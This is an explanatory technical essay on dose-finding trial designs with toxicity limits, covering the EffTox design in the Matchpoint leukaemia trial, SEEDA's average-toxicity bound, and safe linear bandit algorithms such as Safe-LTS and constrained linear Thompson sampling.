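Matchpoint, a British trial, recruited 17 patients between 2015 and 2018 with chronic myeloid leukaemia in the blast phase, an acute stage with a median survival of 6.5 to 11 months. All of them received a chemotherapy combination known as FLAG-IDA, and the investigators had to find out how much ponatinib, a targeted drug, to add. Unlike in a simulation, patients' outcomes were not always known when the next dose had to be chosen, and no single person could decide how to weigh benefit against harm. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* (Brock, Billingham and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team set up the trial.

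### The EffTox model

EffTox is the Thall and Cook design described earlier, with separate curves for toxicity and efficacy. Each dose enters the model as x, the logarithm of the dose minus the average logarithm of all the doses. Toxicity follows the same kind of curve as in Aziz and colleagues' simulations, while efficacy has a squared term in place of their plateau:

b(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ₀ − γ₁x − γ₂x²)).

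Efficacy can therefore fall at higher doses as well as level off. The sixth parameter, c, links efficacy and toxicity within a patient, so the team recorded each patient's result as one of four types: efficacy alone (E), toxicity alone (T), both (B) or neither (N). The groups NTE and NNB each contain one response and one toxic event, but they can lead to different next doses because in NNB both happened to the same patient.

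A dose is admissible in Matchpoint if it meets two conditions:

- The posterior probability that its efficacy exceeds 45% is more than 0.03.
- The posterior probability that its toxicity is below 40% is more than 0.05.

The harm limit θ is therefore 0.40 and the gate threshold is 0.95, even more permissive than the 0.9 used for TS_A. The clinicians chose 45% because chemotherapy alone produces complete cytogenetic responses (no detectable leukaemic chromosome) in 20–40% of such patients, and they hoped the combination would do better. In return, they considered a toxicity rate of up to 40% acceptable.

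### Turning two rates into one score

Among the admissible doses, EffTox picks the one with the highest score. The score comes from trade-off contours, which are curves joining pairs of efficacy and toxicity rates that count as equally good. Matchpoint's neutral contour joins 40% efficacy with no toxicity, 50% efficacy with 40% toxicity, and 100% efficacy with 70% toxicity. Every other pair gets the score

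u = 1 − [((1 − b)/0.60)^p + (h/0.70)^p]^(1/p), with p = 2.07.

A perfect drug scores 1, and any pair on the neutral contour scores 0. A dose that helps 50% of patients and harms 10% scores 0.16. One that helps 60% and harms 30% scores 0.22, so EffTox ranks it higher. With this contour, 10 more responses per hundred patients outweigh 20 more toxic events.

The EffTox score penalises toxicity even below the limit. A rule that picks the most effective dose under 40% toxicity would choose a dose with 60% efficacy and 38% toxicity over one with 55% efficacy and 10% toxicity. EffTox would choose the less toxic dose, which scores 0.24 against 0.15.

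In *Bayesian Adaptive Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy and Toxicity* (Thall, 2012), the contour is a curve through several efficacy-toxicity pairs that physicians name as equally desirable. Brock and colleagues report that Thall later advised choosing a reasonably steep contour instead of asking clinicians for such pairs, because flat contours can leave the design stuck on an inferior dose. This compromise is awkward because the slope is supposed to express how much toxicity a response is worth, so steepening it to make the algorithm explore also changes which dose counts as best. Khan, Yap and colleagues (2013), in *Practical implementation of an adaptive phase I/II design in chronic myeloid leukaemia*, list agreement on the contour among the main obstacles to using EffTox, along with clinicians' preconceptions and the need to educate funding committees.

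### The doses and the starting point

The investigators gave their expectations for four doses.

| Dose level | Ponatinib | Expected efficacy | Expected toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 mg every other day | 20% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 15 mg daily | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 30 mg daily | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 45 mg daily | 60% | 25% |

These guesses carried about as much weight as data from 1.3 patients, so a few real outcomes could outweigh them. The plan was to treat up to 30 patients in groups of three.

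The first group was to receive dose level 3, which was 30 mg. Phase I trials usually start at the lowest dose, but 30 mg was the lowest that the clinicians expected to work well enough, and patients this ill may not get a second chance after an ineffective dose. An earlier study had also given patients 45 mg a day without the chemotherapy, which made 30 mg seem tolerable in combination.

### Working out the decisions beforehand

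A group of three patients, each with four possible outcomes, can produce 20 different group results. The team calculated the next dose for each result before the results came in, and called the resulting lists dose-transition pathways. Planning two groups ahead produces 400 pathways.

The lists exposed a fault in the original settings, which required a probability of more than 0.05 for efficacy as well as for toxicity. Suppose all three patients in the first group have toxic events and no responses. The model then gives these figures:

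| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.489 | −0.534 | −0.777 | −0.817 |
| Probability that efficacy exceeds 45% | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.200 |
| Probability that toxicity is below 40% | 0.919 | 0.758 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

Level 1 has the best score, but the software doesn't allow a trial to skip an untried dose, even when reducing the dose. Level 2 fails the efficacy condition, so the trial can't move down. Level 3 passes the toxicity condition by only 0.001, less than the error in the calculation, and in a sizeable share of runs the software recommended stopping the trial. The team thought three patients were too few to justify stopping, so they lowered the efficacy requirement to 0.03 to make level 2 available.

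Some of the corrected pathways still look strange. If all three patients at level 3 have toxic events, the next three receive level 2. If those three all respond without toxicity, the design moves down again, to level 1. If none of them has a response or a toxic event, it returns to level 3. Brock and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions can seem counter-intuitive, especially early in a trial, and attribute them to the gate and the contours acting together on very little data.

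The pathways also helped when a frail patient's efficacy assessment was late. In the example above, a single response at level 2 determines that the next group gets level 1, so the trial can continue before the other two results arrive.

### How well the gate protected simulated patients

The team tested the final settings in six simulated scenarios. EffTox made the best decision in at least half of the trials in each, but one scenario shows that the gate can give little protection against toxic doses in a trial of 30 patients. In that scenario, level 2 was the best dose, with 60% efficacy and 25% toxicity, while level 3 had 75% efficacy and 55% toxicity, far over the limit. On average, 16.9 patients received level 3 and only 11.6 received level 2. The design recommended level 3 in 35% of trials. The cumulative violation works out at about 2.7 per trial.

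The trial's small size explains much of this. If level 3 had a true toxicity rate of 55%, about 30 patients, the whole trial, would have to receive it before the probability that its rate exceeds 40% passed 0.95. The fitted curve can reach that threshold slightly sooner because it also uses results from other doses.

In another scenario, no dose helped more than 25% of patients. The design correctly stopped 51% of trials and recommended the highest dose in 34%. Doubling the trial to 60 patients raised the share correctly stopped to 78%, but blast-phase leukaemia is too rare for a trial of that size. Stricter conditions would also have stopped more of these trials, but they would have ended some promising ones too.

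### The same data, two recommendations

While studying the pathways, the team found that EffTox could recommend different doses for identical results, which they called dose ambivalence. After the outcomes NTE at level 3, it sometimes recommended level 3 for the next group and sometimes level 4.

The posterior involves an integral over six parameters, which the software can only approximate, with a slightly different error in each run. When two doses have nearly equal scores, that error determines which one ranks higher, so the choice can change between runs. In the example the team examined, the scores had usually moved far enough apart after 15 simulated patients for the problem to disappear.

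Brock and colleagues ran each calculation several times. If the recommendation varied, they looked at the full distribution of each dose's score and consulted independent clinicians and statisticians on the trial's steering committee. More computing power would give a consistent answer, but they preferred to treat the inconsistency as a warning that the data couldn't distinguish between the doses.

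EffTox can give different doses for the same data because of numerical error. Thompson sampling would also vary the dose, but deliberately, choosing each dose with a probability that reflects the evidence.

### What happened in the trial

Copland, Slade and colleagues (2022) reported the final results in *Ponatinib with fludarabine, cytarabine, idarubicin, and granulocyte colony-stimulating factor chemotherapy*. Eight UK centres recruited 17 of the planned 30 patients in just over three years. The design allowed doses from 15 mg every other day to 45 mg daily and selected 30 mg daily, the starting dose.

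Of the 16 patients whose outcomes could count, 11 (69%) returned to the chronic phase after one cycle of treatment. Four (25%) had dose-limiting toxicities:

- heart muscle disease together with a severely raised liver enzyme
- a blood clot in the veins of the brain
- a raised pancreatic enzyme
- a severely raised liver enzyme.

Twelve of the 17 went on to have a stem cell transplant, which offers the best chance of long-term survival. Median survival was 12 months, according to AJMC's *Ponatinib, High-Dose Chemo Combo Likely to Benefit High-risk BP-CML* (2022), and 58% of the transplant patients were still alive after a median follow-up of about three years.

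These totals include every assessable patient, whatever dose they received. If we treat the 16 patients as a single group with a uniform prior, the probability that efficacy exceeds 45% is about 0.97, and the probability that toxicity exceeds 40% is about 0.13. The evidence is good for activity but weaker for safety, and it gives very little basis for preferring 30 mg to the neighbouring doses.

Three patients died from the treatment, one each from heart muscle disease, bleeding in the lungs and bone marrow failure. Only heart muscle disease is listed among the four dose-limiting toxicities. One of the other two deaths may have been that of a patient who couldn't be assessed, and the other may not have met the definition of toxicity, which covered a specified list of events within eight weeks, including serious non-blood-related events caused by ponatinib. Whatever the reason, at least one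 treatment-related death seems not to have affected the harm posterior. Copland and colleagues considered three deaths no more than expected in such ill patients receiving intensive chemotherapy, but the trial had no comparison group to confirm this.

### Taking the best dose or drawing one

EffTox always chooses the admissible dose with the highest score. Like any greedy rule, it can settle on a worse dose. To address this, Thall randomises patients with equal probability among the safe doses whose scores are within a set margin of the highest. The margin may shrink during the trial, as it does in MTA-RA.

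Thall illustrates this with a design for a melanoma trial of three doses and up to 36 patients. The first nine patients get the dose that looks best, and randomisation begins after them. In one simulated scenario, the design found the best dose in 74% of trials. Thall argues that giving some patients a dose that looks slightly worse is often the more ethical choice, because in his simulations more patients ended up on doses that really were better.

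This isn't quite Thompson sampling, because every dose inside the margin has the same chance as the leader.

No real dose-finding trial seems to have been clearly reported as choosing doses by Thompson sampling, though it is hard to prove that none exists. Wang, Wu and Yang (2026) reviewed 11 designs for drug combinations in *A narrative review of adaptive Phase I/II clinical trial designs*. Eight of the designs adjust randomisation in response to results, but the review found few real trials that had used any of the 11. One of the eight, by Huang and colleagues (2007), comes close to Thompson sampling. It screens combinations for safety with a modified 3+3 rule, then uses posterior probabilities of response to assign more patients to the combinations that seem to work better.

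### The dispute over adaptive randomisation

Randomisation that changes the odds of each treatment as results arrive is controversial even where safety isn't the issue. One objection is that bad luck can lead it to assign most patients to the worse treatment. Suppose treatment A helps 50% of patients and B helps 30%, and one patient has tried each. There is a 15% chance that A failed and B succeeded. In that case, Thompson sampling with uniform priors would give the next patient B with probability 5/6. Trials can reduce this risk by allocating patients equally at first or capping the odds, but both also reduce the benefit of adapting.

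Time trends are a more serious problem, because they can make equally good treatments look different. For example, the response rate for two equally good treatments might rise from 30% to 50% halfway through a trial, perhaps because healthier patients begin to enrol. If 50 patients get each treatment in the first half, and 80 get A and 20 get B in the second, the overall response rates are 42% for A and 36% for B. Comparing patients only with others treated in the same period removes the error, but it requires enough patients on both treatments in every period.

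Unequal groups also make a comparison less precise. With similar response rates, a trial that splits its patients 80 to 20 needs about 156 people to match the precision of a trial that splits 100 people evenly. Defenders of adaptive randomisation can answer that precision isn't the only aim, because in a rare disease the people in the trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment. And when a trial has many options, moving patients away from the poor ones can leave more for comparing the good ones.

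Some of these objections apply to dose-finding with or without randomisation. EffTox also reacts to early bad luck, and it gives different doses at different times, so a change in the patients over Matchpoint's three years of recruitment could look like an effect of the dose. Randomising among several doses at the same time would give some protection against this, provided the analysis accounts for time.

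### Patients still under observation

Matchpoint could use EffTox because both outcomes were available within eight weeks. But many cancer treatments run for several cycles, and toxicity or response may appear in any of them. In *Joint time-to-event partial order continual reassessment method*, Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2025) point out that a trial would take infeasibly long if each group had to complete its follow-up before the next could start. Ignoring patients still in follow-up wastes information, and counting them as free of toxicity makes a dose look too safe.

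Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2024) introduced the Joint TITE-CRM, a time-to-event (TITE) method that gives partial weight to patients who have not completed follow-up. If F is the probability of toxicity over the full follow-up, the model uses wF as the probability of toxicity for a patient who has completed u of τ cycles, where w = u/τ. Once a patient has a toxic event, w becomes 1.

A patient who has had no toxic event is stronger evidence that a dose is safe the longer they have been followed. For example, consider a three-cycle follow-up and a dose whose toxicity rate is either 30% or 60%. If the patient has had no toxic event after one cycle, the likelihood is 1 − 0.30/3 = 0.90 under the lower rate and 0.80 under the higher, which favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.125. If there is still no toxic event after all three cycles, the likelihoods are 0.70 and 0.40, and the factor rises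 to 1.75.

Responses are weighted the same way, except that a patient who has a toxic event leaves the trial. If that patient has not responded by then, their response weight stays at the fraction of follow-up completed.

These weights assume that events are spread evenly over time. In Barnett and colleagues' simulations, a dose at the toxicity target caused an event in 30% of patients in the first cycle and 39.1% over all three, so most of the harm came early and the weights were too cautious. If most of the harm came in the last cycle, one cycle without an event would count for too much, and the trial might increase the dose before the harm appeared.

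Simulations compared the method, which uses partial follow-up information, with a version that waits for complete follow-up, running 1,000 trials in each of 20 scenarios. Waiting made the final choice only slightly more accurate and more than doubled the average length of a trial. With most of the early stopping rules switched off, trials that waited took up to seven years on average, while those using partial information took less than three.

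Two of the other designs exposed far fewer patients to unsafe doses because they increased the dose more cautiously, but they also chose the right dose less often. The Joint TITE-CRM was generally more likely to classify a dose as admissible, which is a weakness when no dose is good enough.

### Consent, stopping rules and oversight

An algorithm is only one of the protections in a trial. ISRCTN's *Management of Transformed Chronic myeloid leukaemia* (2014), Matchpoint's record in a public trial registry, lists informed consent as a condition of entry and significant heart disease, a history of pancreatitis and abnormal pancreatic enzymes as grounds for exclusion. A research ethics committee approved the trial in December 2013, before anyone enrolled. These checks lower the risk at every dose but can't remove it, as the later heart and pancreatic toxicities show.

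Besides the drug's known side effects, patients consenting to an adaptive trial need to know that their dose will depend on what happened to earlier patients, and that it may still be uncertain whether that dose is the best one. If the design draws doses at random, they need to know that too.

EffTox ends a trial when no dose is admissible. Barnett and colleagues add simpler rules that don't depend on the fitted curves. One permanently excludes a dose, and all higher doses, if all of the first three patients have toxic events in the first cycle, or four of the first six, or five of the first nine. One of Matchpoint's pathways allowed the trial to return to 30 mg after three toxic events in three patients. This rule would have prevented that. It uses less information than the model, but a doctor can check it by hand, and a poor choice of prior or contour can't override it.

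Many trials also have a data monitoring committee of clinicians and statisticians who are independent of the trial team. The committee reviews the results as they accumulate and can advise the team to pause or stop the trial. It can respond to harms that the algorithm doesn't record, such as a death that falls outside the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity.

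## SEEDA: a limit on the average toxicity of a trial

Matchpoint's gate and the one in TS_A judge each dose separately, and neither comes with a proof of how much harm a whole trial will cause. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, tried to provide one. Their algorithm, Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation (SEEDA), aims for as many responses as possible among the trial's patients while keeping average toxicity within the harm limit:

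maximise E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] subject to P[(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n ≤ θ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here Xₜ is 1 if patient t responds and 0 otherwise, Yₜ is 1 if patient t has a toxic event and 0 otherwise, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit, such as 5%.

### One parameter for toxicity

SEEDA's toxicity curve is simpler than the two-parameter curves described earlier:

hₖ(a) = sₖᵃ.

Each dose has a number sₖ between 0 and 1, which is fixed before the trial and increases with the dose. The only unknown is a, which all the doses share. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a larger a means lower toxicity at every dose.

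To estimate a, the algorithm finds, for each dose, the value of a that reproduces the observed toxicity rate. If sₖ is 0.30 and 38% of the patients on that dose had toxic events, the value is about 0.80. The algorithm then averages these values, weighting each dose by its number of patients. The average, â, is a point estimate with no posterior. The algorithm instead represents uncertainty with a safety margin, α, which shrinks as the trial goes on.

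### Which way the margin points

A dose is admissible if its toxicity is within the limit when a equals â + α. Suppose the sₖ for six doses are 0.02, 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.8, the margin is 0.2 and the limit is 35%. Doses 1 and 2 are well within the limit. The others come out as follows:

| Dose | Margin subtracted (a = 0.6) | Best estimate (a = 0.8) | Margin added (a = 1.0) |
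|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| 5 | 49% | 38% | 30% |
| 6 | 58% | 48% | 40% |

SEEDA adds the margin, so dose 5 remains allowed even though its estimated toxicity is over the limit. Subtracting the margin would have excluded dose 5 and also dose 4, which is probably safe.

The rule removes a dose from the admissible set only when the data show with high confidence that the dose is too toxic. This is weaker than what Shen and colleagues describe, which is a set of doses that meet the limit "with high confidence". Their first lemma fits this reading, since it guarantees that a dose within the limit has at most a probability δ of being wrongly excluded. That guarantee does not protect patients from toxic doses. Their protection comes from a second lemma, under which a dose over the limit becomes very unlikely to remain admissible once the trial has enough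 data.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) calls this kind of filter optimistic. A pessimistic filter admits a dose only after the data have shown it to be safe, so it usually needs a safe baseline to start from.

### Choosing among the admissible doses

SEEDA is optimistic about efficacy too. It gives the next patients the admissible dose with the highest value of

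observed response rate + √(c · ln t / Nₖ),

where t is the number of patients so far, Nₖ is the number who received dose k, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 2 and 100 patients have been treated. A dose with 24 responses in 40 patients scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08, and one with 4 responses in 10 patients scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36. SEEDA picks the second dose. Thompson sampling with uniform priors would prefer it to the first only about 13% of the time. Both methods try neglected doses, but SEEDA's choice is fixed once the data are in.

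Random draws would also work with this sort of filter. One of Chen and colleagues' algorithms closely resembles the two-posterior method described at the start, but its gate threshold rises with time. In the version they preferred in simulations, the threshold rises from 0.90 at the ninth exposure to 0.99 at the ninety-ninth. The algorithm outperformed the versions with confidence bounds in 500 simulated runs based on the secukinumab trial. For a version with a slightly different threshold, there is a proof that unsafe exposures grow only logarithmically.

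Chen and colleagues warn against drawing the harm rate as well and comparing the draw with the limit. If the best setting's harm rate is exactly at the limit, about half the draws will exceed the limit however much data there is, so the algorithm never stops switching to worse settings.

### The bound on unsafe allocations

Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients on doses over the limit is at most

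t₁ + U/(2ε²), where t₁ = ½ · (C·K/|Δ − ε|)^(2/g) · ln(2K/δ).

K is the number of doses, and U is the number of doses over the limit. Δ measures how close the nearest dose is to the limit, on the scale of a. C and g describe the toxicity curve, and ε is a positive number chosen for the proof. The length of the trial doesn't appear in the bound, so the number of unsafe allocations stays below a fixed ceiling however long the trial runs.

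The bound is very high, though. For six doses, two of them unsafe, with δ = 0.05, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 592,000 patients if g is 2/3, as Shen and colleagues' advice on choosing the parameters implies, and C is a generous 1. That is far more patients than any dose-finding trial enrolls.

With the same constants, the margin would be about 0.87 after 900 patients, and all six doses in the table above would still be admissible if the true a were 1. SEEDA dropped dangerous doses much sooner in the simulations, so it presumably used a far smaller margin than the proofs require.

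The ceiling also depends on δ. Shen and colleagues show that the efficacy lost grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, n, if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the term ln(2K/δ) then grows with n, and so does the ceiling on unsafe allocations. If δ stays fixed, the ceiling stays fixed, but the bound on lost efficacy grows in proportion to n.

### Results in simulated trials

The main simulation had six doses, a toxicity limit of 35% and 300 cohorts of three patients, and was repeated 1,000 times. In the supplement, Shen and colleagues give n = 100 for the published dose shares. The true toxicity rates were 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. Efficacy was 10% at the first dose, 35% at the second and 60% at the third and above.

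They compared SEEDA with a version of Thompson sampling that draws efficacy rates and ignores toxicity until the final recommendation. They also tested SEEDA-Plateau, which assumes that efficacy rises with dose and then levels off. This algorithm finds the admissible dose with the best response rate so far and usually chooses between that dose and its admissible neighbours. At the end, it recommends the dose where the plateau seems to begin, or the highest dose within the limit if that is lower.

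The table shows the results for this trial and two others. The average toxicity and response rates follow from the published dose shares.

| Trial | Result | SEEDA | SEEDA-Plateau | Thompson sampling, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | Allocations over the limit | 17.2% | 15.9% | 45.9% |
| | Average toxicity | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| | Average response | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| Second scenario | Allocations over the limit | 26.6% | 14.3% | 88.7% |
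| | Average toxicity | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| | Average response | 52% | 51% | 67% |
| "neurodeg" | Allocations over the limit | 0.7% | 0.7% | 88.1% |
| | Average toxicity | 21% | 21% | 68% |
| | Average response | 39% | 39% | 54% |

In the main simulation, SEEDA spared many patients a toxic dose and lost only about four responses per hundred. It recommended doses 3 and 4 almost equally often (47.2% and 47.4%) because both are safe and equally effective. SEEDA-Plateau recommended dose 3, the less toxic of the two, 86.6% of the time.

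Unconstrained Thompson sampling also had average toxicity below 35% in that simulation, even though nearly half of its allocations were to doses over the limit. SEEDA looks much better on the share of unsafe allocations, but its constraint limits average toxicity rather than that share.

The Thompson sampling version is also a rather weak baseline, since it has no safety rule while patients are being treated. In the second scenario, doses 3 and 4 have the same rates as in Aziz and colleagues' scenario 5. SEEDA made 26.6% of its allocations over the limit, compared with 21.8% for their plain Thompson sampling and 10.6% for TS_A. The trials differ in length and in their models, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no reason to think that SEEDA protects patients better than TS_A. Shen and colleagues didn't test TS_A.

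### The "neurodeg" test

The contrast is largest in the trial built from a data set called neurodeg. Its five doses have toxicity rates of 1%, 8%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and efficacy rises with dose from 1% to 57%. The most toxic dose is therefore also the most effective, so a method based only on efficacy will move toward it. Thompson sampling gave that dose 64.7% of allocations. In the main simulation, the four highest doses were equally effective, so maximizing efficacy did not favor the most toxic one. The larger gap in the neurodeg trial therefore comes mostly from the shape of its efficacy curve.

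R Documentation's *Neurodegenerative disease simulated longitudinal dose-finding data set* describes neurodeg as simulated data modelled on a real phase II study with a placebo and four doses, although Shen and colleagues present it as real-world data. It contains no toxicity outcomes, so Shen and colleagues generated them from SEEDA's own toxicity formula. This guaranteed that the algorithm's assumption about the toxicity curve was correct.

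A real drug might not fit the formula, and even the main simulation may not. If the sₖ there were the trial's prior guesses, the six numbers in the example above, then dose 1 needs an a of about 1.18 to match its true toxicity and dose 6 needs about 0.56. The average of all six values, weighted by the share of allocations SEEDA gave each dose, is 0.93. At that value the curve puts dose 5 at 33%, which is inside the limit, but its true toxicity is 45%. SEEDA used dose 5 less than this would suggest, so the simulation may have used a different curve. Still, a curve of the wrong shape can keep an unsafe dose admissible no matter how many patients the trial treats.

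### The opening sweep

SEEDA begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic. In the neurodeg trial, the two unsafe doses each received 0.33% of allocations, or one in 300, so this first round accounts for all of SEEDA's unsafe exposures there. If each allocation was a cohort of three, about four of the six patients would have had a toxic event. Doctors testing a new drug would hardly accept giving anyone the highest dose before seeing the results at lower ones. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) limits how far the dose can rise between cohorts, even when the model's estimates support a much larger jump.

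The sweep also exposes a flaw in the theorem about average toxicity. Shen and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average exceeds θ by no more than a small slack, and they allow any trial length and any slack above zero. But the average toxicity rate in the neurodeg sweep is (1 + 8 + 30 + 60 + 80)/5 = 35.8%, so a trial that ended after the sweep would always exceed a 35% limit.

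The proof seems to get the direction of the margin wrong. It bounds the chance that â is too high by more than α, which would be the right error to control if SEEDA subtracted the margin. In a long trial, the average toxicity should still end up within the limit or very close to it because SEEDA eventually stops using the unsafe doses, but this doesn't protect the early patients.

### Trials of realistic size

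The main SEEDA simulation had 900 patients, whereas *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*, a review of 106 protocols, found a median of 30 patients in the dose-finding part of cancer trials.

*SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with SEEDA, later tested a related method in simulated trials of a more realistic size. Each trial had 60 patients and had to find the right one of 12 two-drug combinations. One of the methods compared was a version of SEEDA's dose allocation adapted to combinations, which reportedly recommended the wrong combination more than half the time. Twelve combinations are harder to tell apart than six doses, but the paper still concludes that the long-run guarantees of bandit methods mean little in such trials with fewer than 100 patients.

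### What an average permits

In the forty-patient trial described at the start, cautious doses offset dangerous ones in the average. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of this with two settings. One helps half of the people who receive it and harms nobody, while the other helps everyone and harms everyone. If the average harm rate may not exceed 35%, the most beneficial plan gives the second setting to 35 of every 100 people. This raises the benefit rate from 50% to 67.5%, but all 35 of those people are harmed. A limit on each exposure would rule out the second setting.

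The same thing can happen when a single safe setting would do just as well. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, a setting exactly at the limit was as beneficial as one above it. Two algorithms designed for average limits still used the more harmful setting at least 8,000 times in 50,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, which judges each setting separately, used it about 550 times.

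SEEDA's filter also checks each dose separately, so it is stricter in the long run than the problem it was designed to solve. It never deliberately uses low toxicity among earlier patients to offset a more toxic dose later. SDF-Bayes, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues propose, can do this. It adds up 0.35 for each patient, including the next one, subtracts a cautious estimate of the toxicity of every dose already given, and accepts its preferred dose if that dose's estimated toxicity is no more than the remainder. After three patients on a dose with an estimated toxicity of 10%, the remainder for the fourth is 4 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.10 = 1.1, so the safety constraint would allow even a dose certain to cause a toxic event. SDF-Bayes wouldn't normally choose such a dose, because it aims for toxicity close to 30%.

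## Constrained linear Thompson sampling: what can be guaranteed in every round

A limit that applies only on average allows dangerous choices if cautious ones offset them. Safe linear bandit methods instead apply the limit to every round, meaning every single exposure. Some of these algorithms provably keep every choice within the limit, except for a small accepted chance that the guarantee fails. This protection reduces the benefit somewhat, and it depends on assumptions that few drug trials would meet.

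### Mixtures instead of a menu

In a safe linear bandit, a setting is a list of amounts, x = (x₁, …, x_d). Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, give the example of a cocktail of d drugs. Each unit of drug i adds wᵢ to the expected benefit and vᵢ to the expected harm, so

benefit = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d and harm = v₁x₁ + … + v_d·x_d.

The experimenter does not know the weights at the start. After each round, they see a noisy measurement of the benefit and another of the harm. The aim is to use the most beneficial mixture whose expected harm is at most θ. There can be several kinds of harm, such as damage to the heart and the liver, each with its own weights and limit.

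Suppose two drugs have benefit weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and harm weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The harm limit is 0.20, and the amount of each drug can be anything from 0 to 1. The second drug gives more benefit per unit of harm, so the best mixture uses a full unit of it. That adds 0.10 of harm, and the remaining 0.10 allows 0.2 units of the first drug. The mixture (0.2, 1) has a benefit of 0.42 and a harm of exactly 0.20. The best mixture is often exactly at the limit, because if its harm were lower, it could usually include more of a beneficial drug. An algorithm therefore has to find the edge of the safe region, ideally without crossing it.

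Over T rounds, the cumulative violation is

Σ max(0, harm(xₜ) − θ).

If there are several limits, only the largest excess in each round counts. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) likewise counts regret only in rounds that fall short of the best safe mixture, so a round that beats this mixture by breaking a limit does not offset regret from other rounds.

An algorithm that alternates between (0, 1) and (0.4, 1) has harms of 0.10 and 0.30 and benefits of 0.30 and 0.54, so its average harm and benefit match those of the best safe mixture exactly. Over 100 rounds, however, its cumulative violation is 50 × 0.10 = 5 and its regret is 50 × 0.12 = 6. Harm below the limit in one round doesn't offset harm above it in another. To keep both totals low, an algorithm has to stay close to the best safe mixture in nearly every round.

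### Three ways to treat an uncertain harm

Safe-LTS, the algorithm of Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, draws only the benefit weights at random. For harm it uses a pessimistic bound and allows a mixture only if

estimated harm + safety margin ≤ θ.

The margin is wide for mixtures unlike those tried so far and narrows as data accumulate. Safe-LTS is close to the basic two-posterior method, which checks harm first and then draws a benefit, but its safety check is far stricter than those in the cancer designs. It bars every mixture that the data have not yet shown to be safe, whereas TS_A barred a dose only if it was very probably too toxic.

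A strict gate can also stop the learning. Early on, the best mixture may lie outside the allowed region, and the region grows only if the algorithm keeps choosing mixtures near its edge. Moradipari and colleagues solve this by multiplying the usual noise in the random draws by 1 + 2M/θ, where M is the largest benefit that the assumed bounds on amounts and weights permit. With M = 1 and θ = 0.20, the factor is 11. The regret then grows with T at the same rate as in linear Thompson sampling without a safety constraint.

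The simulations used four-dimensional problems and 10,000 rounds. Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as a version given the true safe region from the start. A simple alternative that replaced the random draw with an optimistic bound generally did poorly, because it explored the edge of the safe region too little. Another, with a wider bound, beat Safe-LTS on many problems but failed on others. Random draws therefore seem to help a safety-constrained algorithm expand its safe region, though they aren't the only way.

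DOSS, which Chen and colleagues introduced under the name DOSLB, is optimistic about both benefit and harm. It allows any mixture that would be safe under at least one plausible set of harm weights, then takes the one with the highest plausible benefit. It needs no baseline. Under mild conditions its regret grows only with the square of ln T, but its cumulative violation can grow with √T.

Chen and colleagues argue that small violations are often acceptable. The limit applies to expected harm, so even a mixture within it will injure some people, and the body usually responds gradually to a slightly higher dose. If we ignore excesses below some fixed tolerance, DOSS's violation grows only with the square of ln T. This argument is fair when the limit is itself a rough judgement, but it doesn't help much in the early rounds, when DOSS may choose a mixture far over the limit because no data have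 ruled it out.

DOSS is also very slow to compute. The standard shortcut solves (2d)^(m+1) optimisation problems per round, where m is the number of limits. With nine drugs (d = 9) and nine limits, that is about 3.6 trillion problems per round.

Constrained linear Thompson sampling (COLTS) draws benefit and harm weights at random, then finds the best mixture under those weights. Gangrade and Saligrama developed three versions, which differ in what the experimenter must know beforehand.

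### S-COLTS, step by step

S-COLTS is the version for an experimenter who has a safe baseline. Take the two drugs again and let the baseline be no treatment, with a harm of exactly zero. One round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm estimates the weights from all earlier results. Suppose it gets benefit weights of 0.55 and 0.30 and harm weights of 0.50 and 0.12.
2. It perturbs these estimates. For each drug it draws a random shift, usually larger where data are scarce, then adds the shift to the benefit weight and subtracts it from the harm weight. Shifts of 0.10 and −0.02 give benefit weights of 0.65 and 0.28 and harm weights of 0.40 and 0.14.
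3. It solves for the best mixture under the drawn weights, which is (0.15, 1).
4. It checks this mixture against the original estimates and scales it back if necessary. The estimated harm is 0.195, and if the safety margin is 0.045, the harm could be as high as 0.24. The algorithm moves the mixture towards the baseline until this upper bound is 0.20, which means using five-sixths of each amount, or about (0.125, 0.83).

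Under the true weights, the final mixture has a harm of about 0.15 and a benefit of 0.325, while the best safe mixture has a benefit of 0.42. As the margin narrows, the scaling removes less and the benefit rises.

Only the last step, the scaling, guarantees safety. It uses a fixed confidence bound, so the guarantee holds whatever noise the algorithm draws in step 2. Drawing the harm weights makes the mixture in step 3 easy to compute. Safe-LTS has to search a region with curved edges, while S-COLTS solves a problem with straight edges and checks safety afterwards.

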